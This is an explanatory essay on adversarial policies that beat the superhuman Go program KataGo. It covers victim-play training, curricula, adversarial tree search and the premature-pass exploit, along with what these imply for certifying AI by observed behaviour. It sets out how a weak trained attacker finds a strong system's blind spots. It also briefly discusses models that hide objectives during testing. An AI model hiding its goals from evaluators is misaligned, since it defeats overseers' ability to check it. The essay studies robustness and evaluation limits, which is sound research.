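# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they show about certifying AI by its behaviour

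## Go, the program KataGo and assurance from observed behaviour

Go is a two-player board game about surrounding territory, and computer programs have played it better than people for roughly a decade. One of the strongest is KataGo, an open-source program that Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. The second program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, including novices. It beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid. Researchers call this kind of program an adversary. They call the program it attacks the victim, and the victim's network stays fixed.

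People judge most AI systems the way Go players judged KataGo, by watching them perform. KataGo had played superbly in public for three years before anyone found the weakness.

The claim "better than people" holds for even games, where both sides start from an empty board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but the terms favoured him. He began the second game with two extra stones, a head start that 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put at about 17 points, and won by 4.5 points. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Programs won the famous even matches, beating Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

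### The game

Go players place stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19 by 19 grid cross. Black moves first. On each turn a player puts one stone on an empty point or passes, and a stone never moves afterwards. *The game of Go*, by Tromp and Taylor, states the whole game in ten short rules, which suit computers because they don't require a referee's judgment.

Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group. The empty points next to a group's stones are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move. One move can capture a group of any size, even forty stones, so misjudging a single group can lose a game.

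A small position in the bottom left corner shows how a group becomes safe. The columns are lettered A to E from the left edge, and the rows are numbered from the bottom. Black has connected stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1. White has stones on A3, B3, C3, D3, E2 and E1. Black's group has two liberties, the enclosed points A1 and C1, and White can fill neither. A white stone on A1 would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the black group would still have C1. A white stone on C1 would fail for the same reason, because the group would still have A1. Enclosed points like these are called eyes. A group with two separate eyes is alive, which means White can never capture it.

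If the stone on B1 is white instead of black, Black still has liberties at A1 and C1, but White can play A1, connecting to B1 and threatening to capture the whole black group by playing C1. Black can capture the two white stones first, but that leaves a single small space which White can fill again, so the black group is dead. Players normally leave a dead group on the board because both know it would be captured.

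A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it need that point to connect, so the opponent can attack some of them and force the owner to fill it. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, which the side with more liberties usually wins. In a seki, whoever starts the capture loses stones, so both groups stay on the board. A ko is a shape in which each side could recapture a single stone forever. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so a player who wants to retake a ko must first play elsewhere, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

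Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones plus the empty points that only their colour reaches. White adds a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. Wu gives 7.5 points as typical, and Wang and colleagues used 6.5. If Black ends with 184 points and White with 177 before komi, Black wins by half a point under a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point under 7.5.

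Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. The bare Tromp–Taylor rules have no such step unless the players add it. If both sides passed with the white stone on B1 in the corner above, Black's five dead stones would score five points for Black. White would get one point, and A1 and C1 would count for nobody, since each touches both colours. If White captured the dead stones first, White would score all eight points. A player who passes too early can therefore lose a won game, and the first exploit against KataGo used this.

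### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is built around a neural network, a large function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. The network takes in the board, the recent moves and the rules. Its policy output gives every legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising, and its value output estimates the chance of winning from the position. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning that each combines the data at a point only with data from nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu added global pooling, which summarises the whole board at intermediate stages and feeds the summary back to every point.

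KataGo could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. Normally it searches first, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree that starts from the current position, with a branch for each move it tries. It grows the tree by playouts. A playout walks down from the current position, picking one move after another, until it steps to a position outside the tree. It adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the new value enters the averages of all the positions along the path. At each step the walk picks the move with the highest score:

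$$\text{score} = V + 1.1\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+N}$$

Here $P$ is the policy probability of the move, $N$ is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and $V$ is the average of the values found after it. $T$ is the total number of playouts across all the moves available at that step. The first term favours moves with good results so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts.

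Take a position with three serious candidates and invented figures, treating $V$ as a chance of winning. The search has made 16 playouts.

| Move | Policy $P$ | Playouts $N$ | Average value $V$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.30 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Z | 0.09 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The policy gives X a higher probability than Y, and the early playouts mostly went to X. But Y has turned out slightly better and has had few playouts, so the next one goes through Y. If Y keeps its average, most of the playouts gradually go to it. When the budget runs out, KataGo picks a move at random, favoring moves with a larger share of the playouts. At low-randomness settings, it nearly always picks the move with the most. The search applies the same rule on the opponent's turns, with the values reversed. KataGo therefore models its opponent as a copy of itself, with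 the same network proposing the replies.

Search can still miss a good move if the policy rates it as very unlikely. Suppose that a fourth move, W, is the only one that saves a large group, and that the policy gives it a probability of 0.001. Wu's version of the formula starts an untried move at the average value of the current position minus a penalty of up to 0.2, and the second term grows very slowly when the probability is this small. If the average settles at Y's 0.56, the search needs about 33,000 playouts before it tries W. Search is good at choosing among moves that the policy already rates as plausible, but it is slow to reach the others and relies on the same network to evaluate them.

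The standard unit of search size is the visit, one position that the program examines before it moves. The search tree starts with one position and each playout adds another, so with one visit the program does no search and chooses its move from the policy output alone.

### Training by self-play

KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without human examples. Its name refers to kata, the martial-arts forms that people practise alone. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the training process as a loop. The network plays better with search than without it, so games played with search give it examples of stronger play to imitate. Training on these examples improves the network, which makes the next round of search stronger.

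For each recorded position the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L = 1.5\log\frac{1}{q} + \sum_m s_m\log\frac{1}{p_m} + k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $q$ is the probability the network gave to the game's actual result, so the first term grows as the prediction gets worse. In the second term, $s_m$ is the share of the search's playouts that went to move $m$, and $p_m$ is the policy's probability for that move; the term is smallest when the two agree. The last term, with a small constant $k$, keeps the weights small. Wu added further targets, such as which player ends the game owning each point, because the result alone gives little information about where on the board a game went wrong. The program also mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each full search, so that it would sometimes try moves it otherwise wouldn't.

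Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. Before a new version of the network could take over the self-play, it had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one. So KataGo's quality control judged each new network only by its results against a closely related one.

Volunteers have continued the training on donated computers. The network that the attackers called Latest was the strongest with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments in 2022. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one such chip running for a day) and 56.6 million self-play games. Latest is no longer the newest network, since the KataGo training site announced a larger and very strong one in April 2026.

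### How strong is Latest?

The Elo system gives each player a single rating. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent is expected to win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the games between them, so a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins in eleven.

Wang and colleagues estimated Latest's rating on the human scale by chaining several comparisons. They began with ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, who was then rated 3,845, which puts it at 4,245 or more. ELF OpenGo's final version was about 150 points stronger, and the original KataGo of 2019 roughly matched that version, so both are rated near 4,395 when they search 80,000 visits a move. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo at 1,600 visits, a deficit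 of about 823 points. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points. Subtracting both amounts from 4,395 gives Latest a rating of about 2,738 without search.

| Player | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latest, no search | 2,738 | weak professional |
| Latest, 8 playouts a move | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
| Best human in 2022 | 3,845 | |
| Latest, 512 playouts a move | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best human |

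By this estimate, play becomes superhuman at around 128 playouts. At 512, the Elo formula predicts about 98 wins in 100 against the best human. These numbers are rough, because the initial 90% is an assumption and each step assumes that a rating earned against one opponent carries over to the next. An independent check of the no-search network gives a broadly similar result. On the online server KGS, bots running a slightly weaker network without search ranked alongside top-100 European players. But Wang and colleagues point out that this comparison is also imperfect, because people on a server can play a bot repeatedly and adapt to it, while the bot stays the same.

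KataGo's developers also publish ratings from games between its own networks. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a network rated at about 13,489 on that scale. This rating cannot be compared with a human rating of 3,845.

Husna and Müller's study is more useful for showing that a program can be superhuman, meaning stronger than people, without playing perfectly. They took endgame positions simple enough for another program to solve exactly and had KataGo play them out against the solver, giving KataGo 500 visits a move. In one set of positions that KataGo should have won, it kept the win 90.8% of the time; in another set it always did. More search usually helped, but in some positions KataGo found a winning move after a short search and dropped it for a losing one after a longer search. Those positions are decided by half a point, though, and a strong human could easily miss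 the same moves. Failing to notice that a huge group is about to die is a much more basic error, and the endgame results gave no reason to expect it.

### Average case, worst case and behavioural assurance

Write $w(o)$ for a program's chance of beating an opponent $o$. Its average-case performance is

$$\sum_o p(o)\,w(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is how often each opponent turns up. Its worst-case performance is the smallest value of $w(o)$ over every possible opponent, however strange. Tournament results and ratings estimate the average, and only for the mix of opponents who happened to play.

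A program's average win rate can be very high even if it loses almost every game against a particular strategy. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against one unusual strategy. If one opponent in ten thousand uses that strategy, the overall win rate falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which no one would notice. But an opponent who knows the strategy can use it in every game, and the program will then win only 3% of the games they play.

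The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call this cycle non-transitivity. Elo ratings cannot represent it because they give each player a single number. Wang and colleagues treat it as the mark of a real attack, because an opponent that beat KataGo by being better at Go would beat the amateurs too.

Go players had behavioural assurance about KataGo, meaning justified confidence that comes from watching what a system does in tests. Assurance can also come from inspecting how a system works inside or proving something about it. Much of the safety evidence about AI systems is behavioural and comes from evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks, and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for failures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes such results as "empirical" evidence,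 one of several kinds that can be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observed behaviour is enough to show that a system has some capability, and often to show that it meets narrow, well-specified limits on bias or robustness. They hold that behaviour cannot show the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

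KataGo conceals nothing, so it is a simpler case than the concealment that worries Seth and Sankarapu, though in some ways a more awkward one. Its test games showed that it can play at a level no human reaches, but they did not rule out a legal opponent that could reliably beat it, because hardly anyone had steered a game into the positions where it goes wrong. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu count robustness as testable if someone has specified it, but "plays soundly against anybody" specifies very little.

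## Before late 2022: why self-play strength was expected to bring reliability

Before anyone attacked KataGo, there was a reasonable argument that it would be very hard to trick. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program that trains by self-play faces a copy of itself that benefits from its mistakes. If the network tends to leave its groups too weak, the copy can capture them, and training then pushes the network away from the moves that led there. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo as a target partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train them away.

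Work on image classifiers gave some support to the expectation that self-play would bring reliability. Developers can train a classifier on images that an attacker has altered to fool it, which makes it somewhat harder to fool but takes a lot of computation. Self-play already includes an attacker, because the program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it.

### Self-play and Nash equilibrium

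A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can push the player's average result below a fixed level, the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. Go needs no randomness because both players see the whole board, so a perfect fixed strategy exists in principle.

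An idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose a player practises rock-paper-scissors this way against a copy of itself, and both open with rock. Paper is the best reply for the next few rounds. Once paper dominates the history, scissors takes over for a longer run, and then rock for a longer one still. Each run makes up a smaller share of the growing history, so the overall mix approaches one third of each. A player who replied only to the copy's latest move would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Heinrich and colleagues extended fictitious play in 2015 to games that unfold over many moves.

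KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in three ways. Fictitious play requires an exact best reply in every round, while KataGo's network takes small steps towards the moves its own search preferred. The convergence result applies to the average of all past strategies, but KataGo plays its newest network, which it trains on a moving window of recent games. The result also describes the limit of endless play, whereas the main run Wu reported used 241 million training samples for a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

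Developers often depart from such theorems and still get excellent players. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each side sees only part of the board. Its equilibrium-finding algorithm has a convergence proof only for averaged strategies, but the program uses the latest strategy. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. This result is evidence of strength, but it does not provide the guarantee against every opponent that the theorem was supposed to supply.

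Self-play also has a weakness that more games may not fix. If the network wrongly rates a doomed group as safe, its opponent, a copy of the same network, makes the same error and doesn't attack the group. The group survives, and the training data contains no evidence of the mistake. Random noise in the search will sometimes produce a move that exploits the error, but an attack that needs a long run of such moves will hardly ever occur by chance.

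### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the equilibrium guarantee:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the program's strategy, its whole way of choosing moves, including search, and $\sigma$ is an opponent's strategy. $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the program's average result against that opponent. The minimum is the program's worst-case performance, and $v^*$ is the value of the game, the average result that a perfect player can guarantee.

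In Go, a win counts here as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours. A komi with a half point rules out draws, so under perfect play the same colour always wins. A perfect player wins every game with that colour and, against an equally perfect opponent, loses every game with the other, so $v^*$ is 1/2. Exploitability therefore ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1/2 for a player that some opponent beats every time.

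Nobody can check every possible $\sigma$. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculation is feasible in some small games but not in one the size of Go. What researchers can do is train a single adversary, $\sigma'$, and measure how the program does against it. The program's worst result over all opponents cannot be better than its result against this one, so

$$\text{expl}(\pi) \geq v^* - u(\pi,\sigma')$$

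If the adversary wins 97% of its games, the program's average score is 0.03, and its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. The true figure may be higher, because a better adversary might win the remaining games too. A failed attack doesn't give a useful bound. If the adversary wins only 2% of its games, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.98 = −0.48, which adds no information because exploitability is never negative.

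High exploitability is less surprising than it sounds, because a single mistake can cause it. Suppose a program always plays the same way and can be led into one losing mistake when it has the colour that should win. The best possible opponent leads it into that mistake every time, and also wins when it has the winning colour itself, so it wins every game. KataGo certainly makes such mistakes, since Husna and Müller found it making losing moves in won endgames. In practice, what matters is how hard it is to find an opponent that wins. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their adversaries needed, which rules out the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than the victim. People who expected KataGo to be robust expected that beating it would take a player about as good.

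### Does Go become more transitive as players improve?

That expectation fails if Go is enough like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that if each new version beats the one before it, it should also beat all the earlier ones. In a game with cycles, a program can keep beating its predecessor without getting better overall.

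They also proved that any such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(a,b)$ be $a$'s chance of beating $b$ minus one half, and let each player's rating $r(a)$ be its average $\phi$ over the whole pool, including itself. The transitive part of a pairing is $r(a)-r(b)$. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out. Suppose program A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. Their ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

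| Pairing | $\phi$ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors, but the split depends on who is in the pool. If only A and B were present, A would simply look better. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about rock and paper, that a player who seems plainly worse than another may belong to a cycle nobody has yet seen in full.

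Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, gave a more reassuring picture of strong play. (The two papers share three authors, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.) Czarnecki and colleagues nonetheless proved, using an odd construction, that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player first fills their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number of about 1,000 bits. Each then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Because the table can name either player as the winner of any pairing, it can be filled in so that the strategies form an enormous cycle.

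Strategies like these are terrible at Go. Czarnecki and colleagues argued that cycles occur mostly among middling players, whose different styles counter one another, and that results among the best players depend mainly on skill. A diagram of a game with strength on the vertical axis would then look like a spinning top, with a wide middle full of cycles and narrow points at the top and bottom. If KataGo is close to the upper point, anyone who beats it should also beat amateurs.

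The proof about long cycles doesn't cover the upper point, so the evidence for it is experimental. For each of several games, the researchers collected roughly 1,000 players, mostly tree-search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of the whole pool, set aside its players as the first cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means many players of similar strength who counter one another. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. The Go boards, however, were 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, and the strongest players on the 3 by 3 board still varied somewhat in style. *JiangJun* (2023) later found a similar shape in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the strongest non-transitivity at middle ratings.

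Neither pool contained a player trained to beat one particular strong opponent. Changing a random seed produces another ordinary player, and people who play xiangqi online are mostly trying to play well, so such an adversary could exist without appearing in either experiment. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that training a player to beat certain opponents may produce one that beats them but is otherwise very weak. They mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

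The spinning-top hypothesis also doesn't specify how far from perfect play a program can be while still beating every human. Wang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the idea that play at KataGo's level is mostly transitive. But the results could also fit the hypothesis if KataGo was much further from perfect play than its record suggested.

### Warning signs

Go programmers already knew of positions that neural networks handle badly. The best known is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it to escape, the attacker threatens again, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. The fleeing stones escape if they reach a friendly stone and are captured if they reach the edge. Each side has only one sensible move at each step, so a person can read a ladder easily, but the outcome may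 depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Wang and colleagues report that programs misjudged ladders even with thousands of playouts a move. Programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture, which an intermediate player would have seen at once.

KataGo's remedy was to have ordinary code do the reading and pass the answer to the network. The network Wu described receives maps of the stones with one, two or three liberties, the stones a ladder would capture, and the moves that would start a ladder. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) had already used liberty counts and ladders as inputs, though the ladders helped only a little. When Wu removed all the hand-written inputs and two small rules about passing, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. That test measured how fast the network learned,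 not which blunders came back.

Some openings needed a different kind of fix. In the Flying Dagger variations, a player must find strange moves to avoid falling behind, and KataGo's developers added a large collection of examples to its training. For all of these fixes, someone had to notice the problem first.

The idea of training an opponent to find such problems came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used humanoid figures that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The team kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker from scratch, rewarding it only for winning. This took less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner toppled over without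 any contact. The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false view in which the blocker always stood in a typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of its games, but won 99% against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw of its body. Unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

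Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues suggested that self-play can settle into a local equilibrium, in which neither side gains from small changes but a very different opponent still wins.

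There were fair reasons to doubt that this would carry over to Go. The robots were far from superhuman, and the attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling, the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims. Wang and colleagues add that a slight change in a robot's movements can make it lose. A Go program, by contrast, picks from separate moves and can look ahead before choosing one.

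In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues argued that results in ordinary play, the usual measure of game programs, are a poor test of robustness. Poker researchers had already found lower bounds on exploitability with a shallow search and poker-specific rules of thumb. *Approximate Exploitability* replaces these with an adversary that learns by reinforcement learning and uses the victim's own policy in its search. The victim was a Go-playing replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 visits a move. If the players alternated colours, those results put the replica's exploitability at no less than 0.40 and 0.15 respectively. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 800-visit replica played at least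 at the level of a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The results were a warning, but the fall from 90% to 65% left room to hope that a stronger program with a deeper search would be safe.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked Go programs by altering positions instead of playing games against them. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually in territory that one side already owned. A stone counted as meaningless if KataGo, using 800 visits, estimated that playing it changed the winning chances about as little as passing would. In one example, two such stones made KataGo rescue four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group.

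When KataGo searched with 25 visits or fewer, two extra stones were enough to make it choose a losing move somewhere in each of the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. With 50 visits, the attack worked in 68% of the games. Three amateurs reviewed a sample from all the experiments and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones didn't matter. The amateurs could recognise all the bad moves chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, because the mistakes became subtler.

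Lan and colleagues also compared four programs without search. They counted only large errors, where the estimated chance of winning was off by at least 0.7 or the chosen move reduced the chance of winning by at least 0.7. The figures are the share of games in which an attack with up to two stones succeeded.

| Program | Misjudged who was winning | Chose a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 94% | 82% |
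| Leela Zero | 84% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 87% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 89% |

KataGo beat Leela Zero in more than 99% of games at 800 visits, and its move choices were the hardest to disrupt among the four programs. But its estimates of who was winning were easier to disrupt than Leela Zero's or ELF OpenGo's, so greater strength had made only its move choices more robust.

Part of the effect came from the move history, because the policy relied heavily on the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy's output with its output for a reordered history, the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic, since it implies that KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan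 and colleagues acknowledged that they could find positions where KataGo blundered but had no systematic way to lead a game into one.

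## Autumn 2022: the attack method and the first exploit, premature passing

Wang and colleagues' project also started from a constructed position, which their co-author Michael Dennis had designed to fool KataGo. They then trained a program to reach such positions by playing legal moves from an empty board.

### What the attacker can do

Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, meaning that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and read its output but cannot see the weights. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but the researchers did not use them, which kept the method applicable to programs whose weights are not public.

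They also assumed that the victim never changes. This is realistic for KataGo, because a released network is a fixed file, but less realistic for a system that keeps learning while people use it. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, acknowledged this in a Reddit thread that the user xutw21 started soon after the paper appeared. He wrote that many deployed systems might learn from being exploited, so that the same attack would stop working.

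The adversary has no other powers. It can't alter the board or the move history, and it takes turns with KataGo like any other opponent.

### Victim-play and the curriculum

The adversary learns much as KataGo did, except that it plays every game against the frozen victim and trains only on positions from its own turns. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. Because every game is against KataGo, the value output learns to estimate the chance of beating KataGo in particular. Leaving out KataGo's turns keeps the policy output from learning to imitate KataGo's moves, which would produce a weaker copy of the victim.

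The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in Latest, and uses about a forty-eighth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position. It starts with random weights because an attacker without access to KataGo's weights has nothing to copy. But a random network should lose every game to a strong opponent, and if every game is a loss, the results don't show which moves were better.

The researchers solved this problem with a curriculum, a series of gradually harder victims. For the first attack they used six saved versions of KataGo's network, called checkpoints, from different stages of its training. The series began with checkpoint 127, the strongest network of its size (20 blocks), and ended with checkpoint 505, called Latest. None of these victims used search. Whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games, the researchers moved it on to the next checkpoint.

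Checkpoint 127 was a very easy first opponent. Without search, it lost every test game to a script that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. An untrained adversary therefore probably had some wins to learn from almost immediately.

A later run increased the victim's search as well as the strength of its network. It began with checkpoint 39, a much smaller network, and worked up to Latest without search. It then gave Latest 2, 4 and 8 visits a move, and kept raising the number, mostly by doubling it, to 131,072. Once the victim was searching, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the next step. Each step needed little additional training data, but each game took more compute to generate as the victim's visits increased.

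### Searching with a model of the victim

KataGo's search treats the opponent as a copy of KataGo, which makes sense in self-play. An adversary that searched this way would predict KataGo's replies with its own small network and could easily miss a mistake that only KataGo makes. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the adversary's network on the adversary's turns and KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. They call the method Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS.

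On the adversary's turns, the search follows the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $x$ is the position the search has reached and $c$ is the position after a candidate move. $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the probability the adversary's policy gives that move, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ are the numbers of counted positions in the tree from $x$ and from $c$ onwards, and $\bar V(c)$ is the average value to the adversary of the counted positions from $c$ onwards. A move the search has not yet tried gets a provisional value, as in KataGo.

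The formula has the same form as KataGo's own, but its counts leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. The adversary's network never trained on those positions, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

On the victim's turns the search computes no score. In the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, it draws a move at random according to the probabilities in KataGo's policy output:

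$$c \sim \pi^v(x)$$

where $\pi^v$ is the victim's policy.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the adversary can play a sound move that gives it a 30% chance of winning, or set a trap. The trap gives it a 95% chance if KataGo blunders and a 2% chance if KataGo replies correctly. An ordinary search concentrates on KataGo's best reply, so it values the trap at close to 2%, and the adversary plays the sound move. If KataGo's policy blunders 90% of the time, A-MCTS-S values the trap at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 86%, and the adversary sets the trap.

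This model is exactly right if KataGo plays without search. If KataGo searches, it may detect the trap. Suppose that search reduces the blunder rate to 20%. The trap is then worth only about 21%, less than the sound move. A-MCTS-S still values it at 86% because it draws KataGo's replies from the policy alone.

The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, corrects this by running a simulated KataGo search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree. If the simulation uses the same settings as the real victim, the only remaining error comes from the randomness in KataGo's choice of moves. These searches require a great deal of computation. An adversary that examines 200 positions, with a simulated search of 128 visits for each, needs roughly 25,000 network evaluations to choose one move. To save computation, Wang and colleagues sometimes simulated the victim with fewer visits than it really used.

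Wang and colleagues also proposed training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves that KataGo makes against the adversary. This would take as little compute to run as sampling and might be more accurate, but it requires access to the network's weights. An attacker could train a predictor from scratch instead, though Wang and colleagues expected that to take a very large number of games.

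### The pass attack

The first adversary trained on about 92,000 games, using 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute estimated for training Latest. The adversary's best version won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against Latest playing without search.

FAR AI, the AI safety organisation behind the project, published the games on a website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, which describes how the adversary wins. The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo have the rest. It scatters weak stones through KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

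Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side has 60 stones on the board. The adversary has used 40 of its stones to wall off a corner with 80 empty points, and its other 20 are scattered through KataGo's area, which has 161 empty points. If every empty region in KataGo's area touches one of the loose stones, those 161 points count for nobody. The adversary scores 40 + 80 + 20 = 140, and KataGo scores 60, before komi. If KataGo had captured the loose stones before the game ended, it would have won by 241 to 120.

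Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between this adversary and Latest without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. In every game, KataGo's value output after its last move gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when the adversary needed only to pass to win by about 86.

The adversary's network predicted the final score much better than KataGo's did. At the adversary's second-to-last move, its network had a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's, which correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. A network much smaller than KataGo's could therefore learn to evaluate these positions correctly, although it had trained on thousands of games that ended this way. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because its self-play games included almost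 no similar positions.

The researchers also tried simple scripts to see how much skill the attack required. One script, which played random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible, won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search, even though Latest without search plays like a weak professional in normal games. But the scripts won mostly because of the komi, which only White receives, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

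The attack was also partly specific to the network it was trained against. For much of its training, the adversary won over 90% of its games against both Latest and checkpoint 127. As it adapted to Latest, its win rate against the weaker checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. An adversary trained against checkpoint 127 likewise did better against that network than against Latest.

### A small amount of search stops it

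Before KataGo passes, a search can check what happens if the opponent also passes. That would end the game, so the search uses the actual result, a loss, instead of the network's estimate. It needs only a few visits to find the loss, as long as it tries the opponent's pass.

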